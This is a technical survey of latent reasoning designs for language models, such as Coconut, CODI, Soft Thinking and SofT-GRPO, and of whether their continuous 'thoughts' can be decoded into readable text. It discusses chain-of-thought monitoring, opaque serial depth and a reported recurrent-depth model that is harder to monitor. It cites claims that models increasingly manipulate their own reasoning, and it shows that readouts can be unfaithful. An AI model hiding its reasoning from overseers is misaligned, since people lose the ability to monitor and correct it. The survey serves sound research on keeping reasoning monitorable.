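# Latent reasoning designs that stay decodable into tokens

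## What latent reasoning is and what it means to decode it

Language models usually do better on a multi-step problem when they write out the steps, called an explicit chain of thought, before giving the answer. In latent reasoning, the model carries its intermediate steps in continuous vectors, which it feeds back to itself without first turning them into words. A few vectors can replace a few dozen written tokens, so the model answers sooner. But people check the reasoning by reading the steps, and they can't read the vectors directly. Since late 2024, researchers have proposed several designs that aim to let the model reason in vectors that can still be decoded into text.

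### The generation loop

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that turn one sequence of vectors into another. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words). To produce the next token, the model first looks up a vector for each token so far, its token embedding. The layers then rework these vectors one after another, and at each layer a position can draw on the positions before it through a mechanism called attention. The vector that leaves the top layer at the last position, $t$, is the hidden state $h_t$. The output head, a large matrix $W$, turns it into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

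$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The model picks one token according to these probabilities, looks up that token's embedding, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs again.

Picking a token discards most of the hidden state. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research still uses, $h_t$ consists of 768 numbers, but only the identity of one token out of roughly 50,000 returns to the bottom of the stack. Some of the rest survives because later positions can attend to earlier ones. But attention only carries information upward, so layer 5 at a new position can use what earlier positions computed below layer 5 but not what they computed at layer 12. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than the stack can supply therefore has to pass through a written token.

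Safety researchers value this limit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that people can monitor a chain of thought in human language for signs of an intent to misbehave, though it concedes that some misbehavior will go unnoticed. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) offers a way to calculate the limit. It defines "opaque serial depth" as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token. The number of layers limits this depth in an ordinary transformer, and latent reasoning increases it.

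### Coconut and CODI

Much of the later work builds on Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, or compares itself with it. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, cut the generation loop between the hidden state and the next input. Their model skips the output head, the choice of a token and the embedding lookup, and takes the last hidden state itself as the next input vector. Each such vector is a latent thought. If a special marker at position $i$ opens the latent stretch, the input a few steps later is

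$$[e(x_1),\dots,e(x_i),\;h_i,\;h_{i+1},\dots,h_{t-1}]$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$. The swap is mechanically possible because hidden states and token embeddings have the same length, and the model's final normalization layer keeps the hidden states from growing too large. A second marker ends the stretch, and the model goes back to writing tokens. Hao and colleagues tried a small classifier that decides when to stop and also a fixed number of thoughts. Both worked about equally well, so they mostly used the fixed number.

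GPT-2 Small has twelve layers. With six latent thoughts, information can pass through the whole model seven times, for a total depth of 84 layers, without being converted into a word.

A pretrained model has not been trained to use its own hidden states as inputs, so Hao and colleagues teach it in stages. The model first trains on ordinary written solutions. At stage $k$, they replace the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ latent thoughts, where $c$ is the number of thoughts per step. For arithmetic problems, they set $c$ to 2, went through three stages, and then removed the remaining written steps, which left six thoughts and an answer. Without this curriculum, the model did no better than one trained to answer with no reasoning. The method is slow to run because a problem with $n$ thoughts takes $n+1$ forward passes in sequence, even during training.

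Hao and colleagues compute the loss, the quantity that training reduces, only on the text that comes after the latent thoughts. Training therefore rewards a thought for helping to predict that text, and no part of it ties the thought to the words of the reasoning step it replaced. This matters for anyone who wants to read the thoughts, but Hao and colleagues see it as an advantage because the model may find better representations of a step than human language offers.

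Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, suspected that the staged curriculum made the model forget along the way, and replaced it with self-distillation, in which one model serves as its own teacher. The model learns two tasks at once. As the teacher, it learns to write out a solution and then the answer. As the student, it gets only the question, produces six latent thoughts and then gives the answer. A third term in the loss pulls the student toward the teacher at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", by comparing their hidden states at every one of the $M$ layers:

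$$\mathcal{L}_{KD} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\left|\,\mathrm{sg}[h^{l}_{\text{teacher}}] - h^{l}_{\text{student}}\right|$$

The "sg" (stop gradient) means that this term adjusts only the student's side. Shen and colleagues chose the colon because the teacher has by then attended to the entire written solution, so its hidden state there should hold whatever the steps contributed to the answer. They support this with a simplified derivation (without the softmax inside attention) in which a written solution shifts the hidden state at that token, and the student has to learn the shift.

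Two design choices in CODI affect decoding. First, CODI leaves the last written step out of the training solutions. If that step were included, the teacher could copy its result to the colon, and the hidden state there would not need to hold any reasoning. Second, CODI passes each hidden state through a small two-layer network and then normalizes it before feeding it back into the model, whereas Coconut feeds it back unchanged. The vector that a person decodes in CODI is therefore not quite the same as the one the next step receives.

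CODI's latent thoughts don't have targets of their own either. Their training signal comes from later in the sequence, through the answer and the colon, so if the thoughts are readable, that is a by-product.

### Reading a latent thought through the output head

Latent reasoning steps are partly readable, at least in arithmetic. Most of the evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged training version. Yuntian Deng and colleagues made GSM8K-Aug in 2023 by prompting GPT-4 for more problems, which brought the training set to 385,000. Latent reasoning studies generally use a version whose solutions contain only short equations, such as 10 ÷ 5 = 2.

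The simplest way to read a latent thought is vocabulary projection, which passes the hidden state through the output head, as in ordinary token generation, and lists the most probable tokens. Coconut never uses this list, and Hao and colleagues leave the next-token distribution formally undefined during latent reasoning, but they note that one can still compute $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$ for probing.

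Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, show what comes out for a problem from GSM8K-Aug. Carmen takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long did she spend? The reference solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. A Coconut model on GPT-2 Small answered correctly, and its hidden states, in order, projected to these tokens:

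| Hidden state | Most probable token | Also in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | separator before an answer | 3, 10 |
| 2 | 30 | −20, 20 |
| 3 | end-of-text marker | "whereas" |
| 4 | separator before an answer | 5, 8 |
| 5 | 40 | 44 |
| 6 | separator before an answer | 30 |
| 7 | 70 | 74 |

Every number in the solution appears, and each result comes after the numbers used to compute it, with 3 and 10 before 30, 5 and 8 before 40, and 30 and 40 before 70. The model feeds back only the first six states, and the closing marker goes where the seventh would have gone. Shen and colleagues saw something similar in CODI, where intermediate results alternated with vectors that looked meaningless, which they guessed were placeholders or transitional states. In Carmen's problem, some of the in-between states hold the numbers for the next multiplication one or two places down the list. So how meaningless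 such a vector looks may depend partly on how far down the list one reads.

This is less impressive than it may seem. The operators rank far from the top, although "plus" is tenth for state 3, and nothing in the table shows that 30 is a result and −20 is noise. A person who already has the solution can pick it out of the lists, but this is much harder with the lists alone. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search procedure in effect has the solution already, since it starts from the reference answer and works backward, checking whether the numbers required for each step appear at earlier positions.

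Arithmetic also suits the method unusually well because the result of a step is a number, and a small number is often a single token, which the output head can decode directly. No single token expresses a step like "the clause lapsed because nobody renewed it in time". Projection would return a few related words at best, and a reader would have to guess the sentence from them.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

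In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* brought hidden reasoning into the news by reporting that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model Astra with recurrent depth, in which a model runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Greenblatt answered that this would also be true of a model whose depth is low for now but easy to increase (*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*). Pachocki promised more detail on the architecture (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's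 Astra model may be a dangerous step*), but OpenAI's main safety publications on Astra have not supplied it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on September 3, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not mention architecture. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), revised through September 29, does not mention recurrence either. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), published on September 6, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring and gave three reasons, none of them recurrence: reasoning now mixes with communication that OpenAI has to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. An outside tester found that, with written reasoning switched off, Astra could follow a chain of arithmetic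 about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could, a result the tester calls surprising but not proof of anything by itself (*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*).

Recurrent depth is not itself a decodable design. It repeats layers within one token position, and the model still writes a chain of thought in tokens, but the repetition adds computation between tokens that is not read out. People can try to read the state after each repetition through the output head, and some commenters on the post about Astra's architecture have done so with smaller open models. One of them reported that in Ouro-2.6B, more than 95% of tokens came out the same after every repetition. Another pointed out that a single token per repetition is still much worse for monitoring than a more or less coherent written chain. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* sets out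 a way to measure how much serial computation an architecture allows between readable steps, in support of a proposal that AI companies disclose such information.

### Three questions for a builder

A builder can constrain latent thoughts during training so that they stay readable, or leave the model as it is and read it afterward with a separate tool. One such tool is Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, which generate text explanations of a model's internal activations (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). In both cases there are three separate things to find out about the readout, which is the text the decoding method produces.

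**Does text come out at all?** This test is easy to pass. Vocabulary projection returns tokens for any vector, even one full of noise. An auxiliary decoder, a separate model (or a separate mode of the same one) that learns to write out the steps held in latent thoughts, will nearly always return fluent sentences. Fluency is weak evidence about the vectors, since language models write fluently anyway.

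**Does the text contain the reasoning?** Recovery is the degree to which a readout contains the steps of a correct solution. For Carmen's problem, those steps are the three equations, and the projected lists contain most of their content. High recovery can be misleading if the decoder also sees the question, because it might solve the problem itself and produce steps that were not in the latent thoughts. Low recovery is ambiguous when the model got the problem wrong, because the readout is compared with a correct solution. The decoding may have failed, or it may have worked and shown bad reasoning. This ambiguity matters because the wrong answers are presumably the ones a reviewer most wants to understand.

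**Faithfulness** is the degree to which the answer depends on the reasoning stated in the readout. In Carmen's case, one could test this by changing the hidden state that projects to 40 so that it projects to 50, then checking whether the answer changes from 70 to 80. If it stays at 70, the model got its answer some other way, even if the readout looked good. This may happen in practice, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that, on two sets of logic puzzles, latent reasoning models almost always gave the same answer with the latent thoughts removed entirely.

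The opposite failure can also occur, where an answer depends heavily on the latent thoughts but through content that the readout leaves out. Shen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to write only the kind of intermediate results that they could decode from CODI, and it did clearly worse than CODI. They take this as a sign that CODI's latent thoughts contain more than those results. Explicit chain of thought has a similar problem, since a model can write a legible solution but reach its answer some other way.

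## Feeding back weighted mixtures of token embeddings

Coconut and CODI feed back vectors that training never ties to particular words. Another approach stays closer to ordinary generation. The output head computes its probabilities as usual, but instead of choosing one token, the model takes as its next input a soft token, which is an average of the token embeddings weighted by those probabilities. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposed this as a method that needs no training, so anyone can try it on an existing open reasoning model.

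### How Soft Thinking works

If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ and embedding $e_i$, then at each reasoning step Soft Thinking feeds back

$$\tilde{e} = \sum_i p_i\, e_i$$

In practice, Zhang and colleagues keep only the 10 or 15 most probable tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. The loop runs until the most probable token is the marker that ends the reasoning. The model then writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

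Feeding back a mixture of token embeddings avoids a problem with Coconut, which feeds back raw hidden states. In small models, the embedding table and the output head often share their weights, so hidden states and token embeddings occupy roughly the same space. Larger models usually keep the weights separate, so their hidden states may not work as inputs. When Zhang and colleagues fed raw hidden states back into QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, without retraining it, the model solved none of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students. It solved 7% with a plain average of the top five token embeddings and 83% with the probability-weighted average, which suggests that the most likely token needs to dominate the mixture.

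The 83% also depends on a stopping rule called Cold Stop, which uses the entropy of the distribution:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. If it stays below a threshold for a set number of consecutive steps (Zhang and colleagues tried 128 to 1,024), the program inserts the end-of-reasoning marker itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rule, called Cold Stop, is there because the model was not trained on mixtures, and a long run of them can make it repeat itself until it hits the length limit. Without Cold Stop, QwQ-32B's score on AIME 2024 fell to 73%.

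Soft Thinking raised QwQ-32B's average score on three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark from 83.8% to 86.3%, and two other models gained 1.7 and 1.1 points. I would not put much weight on gains of this size, because Zhang and colleagues report the best-performing combination of Cold Stop settings, and on AIME 2024 the method solved 25 of 30 problems where greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, solved 24.

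### What a top-1 readout keeps and drops

Suppose a model is multiplying 43 by 34 and has to choose what to multiply by first. To keep the arithmetic visible, give it three candidate tokens and embeddings with only two numbers each:

| Token | Probability | Embedding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.7 | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0) |
| "30" | 0.2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) |
| "34" | 0.1 | (−1, −1) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
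| Soft token | | | (0.6, 0.1) |

The next input is (0.6, 0.1), which is not the embedding of any token. The entropy is about 0.80 (using natural logarithms), far above the thresholds Zhang and colleagues tried (0.01 to 0.2). This step would therefore reset the Cold Stop counter.

Zhang and colleagues show the reasoning to a person by printing the most probable token at each step, which is a top-1 readout. Here it prints "4" and omits the other 30% of the probability, so the reader can't see that "30" was the runner-up. It would also print "4" if the probabilities were 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, even though the model would then receive a different vector, (0.15, 0.1).

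A builder can log this information. The tokens and their weights specify the soft token completely, so 10 or 15 pairs per step are an exact record of what went back into the model. Coconut's hidden states have no such record in words. The log is tedious to read, though, and it doesn't show which of the listed tokens influenced what the model did next.

On the real version of this problem, the top-1 readout is a fluent 96-token solution, while the ordinary chain of thought takes 157 tokens. The probabilities spread out at connecting words and narrow to almost a single token during calculations. At two steps they are split between multiplying by 4 and multiplying by 30, with 4 more likely, and a few steps later the readout multiplies by 4.

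### The argument that a mixture follows many paths

Why should an average of embeddings help a model reason? The argument in *Soft Thinking* starts from the probability that a model gives answer $a$ to question $q$. In principle this is a sum over every chain of thought the model might write. Taking only the first token, which is $i$ with probability $p_i$,

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_i p_i\, P(a \mid q, e_i)$$

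An ordinary chain of thought follows one term of this sum and ignores the rest. Soft Thinking swaps the order of two operations. Instead of running the model on each token and averaging the results, it averages the tokens and runs the model once:

$$P(a \mid q) \approx P\Big(a \;\Big|\; q, \sum_i p_i\, e_i\Big)$$

Repeating the swap at every step turns an exponential number of chains into a single chain of soft tokens.

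The swap is exact only if the model's output varies linearly between the tokens. Suppose the right answer follows with probability 0.9 after "4", 0.5 after "30" and 0.1 after "34". The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.74. A model that receives (0.6, 0.1) will return 0.74 if it is linear over that region, but otherwise it could return almost anything. Transformers have many nonlinear operations, and the derivation assumes the approximation holds, but no measurement of its accuracy is given. The approximation is safest when one token has nearly all the probability, but then the other paths add little to the sum. Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeat the derivation in *SofT-GRPO* to support their own method and concede that it fails for very spread-out distributions.

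### What models do with a mixture

Two groups have looked at whether pretrained models really follow several paths at once, and both found that they mostly don't.

In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) first checked the accuracy gains by running three 32-billion-parameter models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, using Zhang and colleagues' code. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Its last column shows results with random noise added to the mixture, for reasons explained below.

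| Model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Plain soft tokens | Soft tokens with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 71.57 | 72.13 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 82.64 | 80.06 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 76.85 | 79.21 | 83.41 |

Plain soft tokens scored 2 to 6 points lower than ordinary sampling on all three models. Cold Stop may explain part of the disagreement with the original results, since Wu and colleagues don't mention it when describing the plain method.

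They then took nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B on AIME problems. At each step they examined, they ran the model on the soft token, on its most probable token alone and on its second most probable token alone. The next-token predictions from the soft token almost matched those from the most probable token, and were often about as different from those of the second as two distributions can be.

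This result is unsurprising if most soft tokens already put nearly all their weight on one token. Wu and colleagues therefore also built mixtures by hand, at points where the two leading tokens would take the reasoning in different directions, and gave those tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4. They used the logit lens, which applies vocabulary projection at every layer, to see which continuation each layer favored. Both continuations became more likely in the first two or three layers. After that, the top token's continuation dominated and the other became less likely.

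If the model continues mainly from the top token at every step, the resulting feedback loop makes Soft Thinking approximate greedy decoding, which tends toward generic and repetitive text. The top-1 readouts resembled greedily decoded chains much more than sampled chains did. This resemblance weakened as the chains went on, so the lower-weighted tokens do have some effect, which can build up.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, asked the same question with a direct replacement test. Every 50 steps of a Soft Thinking run, they swapped the current soft token for the embedding of its most probable token, left all the earlier soft tokens in place, and compared the hidden states at five layers:

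| | Qwen2-1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of hidden states (1 = same direction) | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Mean entropy of the mixing weights | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The second row largely explains the first. A two-token mixture has an entropy of 0.18 when one token holds about 96% of the weight. The standard deviation for QwQ-32B is 0.34, almost twice the mean, so most steps must be less mixed than that and a few much more mixed. In the examples of mixed steps that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked at, the candidates were usually prepositions or punctuation, such as two kinds of opening bracket. The choice between multiplying by 4 and by 30 seems to be unusually meaningful.

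The captions on the paper's main layer-by-layer curves give a sample of 500 problems, but the appendix says the curves come from five problems. The appendix also includes curves for the full benchmarks, which agree with the main ones.

Mixtures with equal weights collapse too, so peakedness isn't the whole explanation. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens the same weight, and by the middle layers the representations were again close to those for the top token alone. In another test, they mixed random tokens equally and fed them to Pythia-1B, a small model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. The entropy of the logit-lens predictions dropped sharply in the last layers. It stayed high in a copy of the model with random parameters, and the drop grew gradually over pretraining. They argue that the collapse happens because next-token prediction rewards a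 model for committing to one token.

The collapse onto the top token can't be total, however, because equal weights would then have made no difference. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, QwQ-32B scored 94.0% with three equally weighted tokens, compared with about 96.8% for probability weights with the same Cold Stop setting, and it needed over 1,300 more tokens per problem. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also reran standard Soft Thinking and found no gain in accuracy over ordinary tokens. It scored 96.5% to 96.8% on MATH-500, against 97.1% for ordinary tokens, and about 76% on AIME 2024, against 77%. Its reasoning chains were somewhat shorter.

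Continuous vectors can hold several candidates at once in small models trained from scratch. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained Coconut-style models this way on a graph path-finding puzzle. The latent thoughts gave most weight to the correct next node but kept substantial weight on its neighbors. A two-layer model got 94.5% right with its latent thoughts and 13.8% without them. When the researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on a similar puzzle, removing the latent thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The obstacle therefore seems to be pretraining rather than continuous thoughts themselves.

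Soft Thinking's readout looks good largely because each mixture is almost a single token, so printing the top token leaves little out. But this also means the model is doing something close to ordinary text generation, so the readability isn't evidence that a richer kind of thought can be decoded. The design's speed is also limited because each soft token requires a full run of the model, just like a written one. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that soft-token methods don't bring the large efficiency gains of other latent reasoning methods.

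### Adding randomness

Ordinary sampling escapes the greedy loop because it sometimes picks a less probable token. Wu and colleagues restored this to soft tokens with Gumbel noise, random numbers $\epsilon_i$ from a particular bell-like, lopsided distribution. They add one to each log probability and turn the results back into weights:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + \epsilon_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\log p_k + \epsilon_k)/\tau\big)}$$

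Gumbel noise is useful because the token with the highest noisy score is an exact random sample from $p$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much of the other tokens to blend in. *Soft Spatial Reasoning* (2026) explains, for the same construction, that lower values move the soft token toward the embedding of the top-scoring token, while higher values spread the weight more evenly across tokens.

Take the three tokens from before and suppose the noise comes out as −0.3 for "4", 1.5 for "30" and 0.2 for "34". The noisy scores are then −0.66, −0.11 and −2.10, so "30" wins this time. The weights depend heavily on temperature:

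| | "4" | "30" | "34" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Weight at τ = 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.739 | 0.014 |
| Weight at τ = 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.996 | under 0.001 |

The model's most probable token is still "4", but the next input is mostly "30". A readout therefore has to use the noisy weights $y$, because one based on $p$ would print a step that the model didn't take.

With $\tau$ at 0.5, the noise raised average accuracy 0.4 to 1.1 points above ordinary sampling on all three models Wu and colleagues tested. Noise from a Dirichlet distribution, which also produces valid weights, helped less. It gave either nearly pure tokens or mixtures with little randomness. Wu and colleagues don't claim that noise makes the models reason in parallel, and they doubt that reinforcement learning alone could, since it can only reinforce behavior that the model already sometimes shows.

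### Reinforcement learning on soft tokens

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more probable. Plain soft tokens don't fit this scheme because they involve no randomness. Every attempt follows the same chain of reasoning, and there are no sampled choices for training to make more probable.

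Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, got around this by adding Gaussian noise directly to the mixed embedding, at about a third of the size of a typical token embedding. The probability of a noisy vector $\hat{e}$ then follows from its distance to the clean mixture:

$$\log \pi(\hat{e}) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert \hat{e} - \tilde{e} \rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

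They compared soft training with ordinary token-based training on Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on a single attempt was broadly similar, though it varied by task. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3B got 77.2% of GSM8K problems right with soft training and 75.9% with ordinary training. After training on MATH, a harder set, it got 44.5% on MATH-500 with soft training and 49.1% with ordinary training.

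Soft training did better than ordinary training on Pass@32, the share of problems that at least one of 32 attempts solves. The Llama 3B model trained on GSM8K scored 97.9% on that benchmark after soft training and 94.1% after ordinary training. The original model scored 96.8%, so the advantage comes mostly from keeping variety that ordinary training removes.

Butt and colleagues got their best results by training with soft tokens and then having the model generate ordinary ones. This makes the chain of thought fully readable, but the model does no latent reasoning at run time. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) also generates with ordinary tokens, using mixtures mainly to widen exploration during reinforcement learning. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) blends soft tokens into the correct written solution during supervised training and does not use them afterward.

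SofT-GRPO, by Zheng and colleagues, keeps the soft tokens at run time and uses Gumbel noise in place of Gaussian. During each attempt, it stores the noisy scores $g_i = \log p_i + \epsilon_i$. After an update, the model assigns new probabilities $p'_i$, and the noise that would have produced the same scores is $g_i - \log p'_i$. The formula for the Gumbel distribution gives the probability of that noise:

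$$\log P = \sum_i \Big[-(g_i - \log p'_i) - \exp\big(-(g_i - \log p'_i)\big)\Big]$$

GRPO compares this value before and after the update, as it does with the probabilities of ordinary tokens, so the reward can adjust every token in the mixture instead of only one.

The change of noise also affects decoding. Zheng and colleagues point out that a mixture with Gaussian noise added almost never equals a blend of a few token embeddings, so a short list of tokens and weights almost never describes the model's input exactly. With Gumbel noise, the input is still a mixture of token embeddings, and a log of the tokens and their weights still records it exactly.

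The gains over ordinary GRPO look like this, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO, one attempt | SofT-GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, Pass@32 | SofT-GRPO, Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.28 | 61.39 | 82.39 | 85.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 32.60 | 32.83 | 55.32 | 57.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.69 | 73.74 | 88.12 | 90.18 |

SofT-GRPO's average gain on one attempt is a negligible 0.13 points. The 7B model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 73.76 when run with soft tokens, which it had not been trained to use, slightly more than with SofT-GRPO. The gain in Pass@32 is larger, at about 2.2 points. The main comparison samples ordinary tokens at a lower temperature, which reduces variety, but the advantage held on the 1.5B model when Zheng and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1.4. Training with SofT-GRPO took two to three times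 as long.

In *Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the model instead draws several tokens independently at each step and merges their embeddings. The probability of the step is the product of the probabilities of the draws. The drawn tokens and their weights fully specify the input. With the same two DeepSeek models that Zheng and colleagues used, the method beat ordinary GRPO on all six benchmarks, by an average of about 0.9 points for the 1.5B model and 3.8 for the 7B.

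The test conditions may partly explain those larger gains. Tang and colleagues cap every response at 4,096 tokens, and under that cap the untrained 7B model solves 15.7% of AIME 2024. Zheng and colleagues measured 55.7% for the same model with a limit of 32,768 tokens, where it used an average of about 13,000 tokens per problem. Multiplex Thinking shortens responses, which gives it an advantage when most responses would otherwise exceed the cap.

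### Whether trained mixtures stay peaked

Reinforcement learning might make soft tokens richer, judging by the entropy of the next-token distribution. In the 7B model, this entropy fell to nearly zero under ordinary GRPO but held steady or rose under SofT-GRPO. Butt and colleagues likewise found that soft training kept entropy close to the original model's, while ordinary training lowered it.

But these figures describe the model's probabilities $p$ before the noise and temperature turn them into weights. SofT-GRPO uses a temperature of 0.1, which gave "30" a weight of 0.996 in the example above. At that temperature, even when $p$ is spread out, one token usually dominates the mixture, and that token varies between attempts, much as in ordinary sampling. When Zheng and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.25, training collapsed. They suspect that the softer mixtures fell outside the range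 of inputs the model could handle. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) also reports that this kind of Gumbel exploration is unstable in latent reasoning. So far, stable training seems to require mixtures close to a single token. Multiplex Thinking has no sharpening step, so its mixtures become nearly pure only when the model is confident.

Unusual soft tokens may matter more than the average one. In one GSM8K solution after SofT-GRPO training, the 288th soft token was mainly a blend of "No" and "Yeah". Zheng and colleagues found no such blend in the untrained model's output on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, so they think training probably produced it. They interpret it as a sign that the model was keeping two branches open. But this is a single example, and the model may have been choosing between two ways to start a sentence. In either case, a top-1 readout would show only one of the two words.

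A builder can flag such steps automatically by logging the mixture weights and checking for a large second component. To test whether that component matters, the builder could replace the mixture with its top token, let the model finish, and see whether the answer changes. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' replacement test compares only the hidden states at a single step, and they list soft tokens trained by reinforcement learning among the cases still to be examined.

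## Keeping learned thought vectors close to the token embeddings

A chain of soft tokens stays close to the inputs the model was trained on, but it is nearly as long as a written chain of thought. Coconut needs only a few latent thoughts, but these are raw hidden states, which the input layers never received during pretraining. Several later designs train a model to produce its own latent thoughts while keeping them close to the token embeddings.

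### Why a hidden state makes a poor input

Last-layer hidden states lie in a different region from token embeddings, even in small models. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, compared the two in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on GSM8K problems. They had different means and variances and formed separate clouds when projected onto a few dimensions. This model uses the same matrix for its embedding table and output head, so sharing weights can at most narrow the gap. A hidden state only has to give the right token the highest score at the output head, and it can do that while lying far from the embeddings.

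In *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) trained Llama models on GSM8K and tested them on four sets of arithmetic word problems. When model size increased from 3 to 8 billion parameters, the average score of explicit chain of thought rose from 50.5% to 61.7%, but Coconut's fell from 50.3% to 41.5%. The 8B model has separate input and output embedding matrices. Liu and colleagues also plotted its latent thoughts for twenty questions and found that the vectors for different questions had nearly merged after two steps of Coconut. Vectors that similar can hold little information about any particular question, so there would be little to decode.

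### Three ways to stay near the embeddings

Latent Thoughts Tuning blends the hidden state with a soft token. The model first learns to write out solutions. Liu and colleagues then look for tokens in those solutions to which the model gives a probability below 0.6 or 0.7, and insert up to four latent placeholders before them. At each placeholder the input is

$$e_{\text{fusion}} = \alpha\, h + (1-\alpha)\, e_{\text{pred}}$$

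Here $h$ is the hidden state, $e_{\text{pred}}$ is a soft token made from the most likely tokens that together hold 80% or 90% of the probability, and $\alpha$ is 0.6. The loss is ordinary next-token prediction with the latent thoughts in the context, $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and it doesn't specify what a thought should contain.

Latent-SFT, the method of Deng and colleagues, drops the hidden state and feeds back only a soft token $z_i$, with weights $\alpha_i$ over the vocabulary, but training teaches each mixture to cover several written tokens. A copy of the model acts as an encoder. It reads a written solution with a placeholder after every two or four tokens, and turns its hidden state at each placeholder into a mixture. The main model then has to write the rest of the solution from the question and the mixtures so far, with the earlier written steps hidden from it:

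$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = -\,\text{average of } \log p(x_t \mid Q, z_1, \dots, z_i, \text{text since } z_i)$$

In a second phase, the model learns to produce the mixtures without seeing a written solution. Its own distribution $q_t$ has to match the encoder's weights at latent positions and the correct token $y_t$ at text positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underset{\text{latent}}{\text{mean}}\;\mathrm{KL}(\tilde{\alpha}_t \,\|\, q_t) \;+\; \underset{\text{text}}{\text{mean}}\,\big(-\log q_t[y_t]\big)$$

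KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another, and the tilde means that fresh Gumbel noise is added to the target at every training step. So, unlike in Coconut and CODI, each latent thought has its own target, which is a set of weights over words.

In *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026) treat a written solution as a path through embedding space, with one stop per token. A small linear layer $g$ reads the hidden state and predicts the next move:

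$$\hat{e}_i = \hat{e}_{i-1} + g(h_{i-1})$$

In training, the target for each move is the difference between consecutive token embeddings in a written solution of $m$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \gamma^{\,i-1}\,\big\lVert g(h_{i-1}) - (e_i - e_{i-1})\big\rVert^2$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.999, an error a thousand tokens in is weighted about 37% as heavily as one at the start, so later thoughts can deviate more from the path. The full loss adds next-token prediction on the answer text. At run time the model takes a fixed number of latent steps, often ten, and then resumes generating text.

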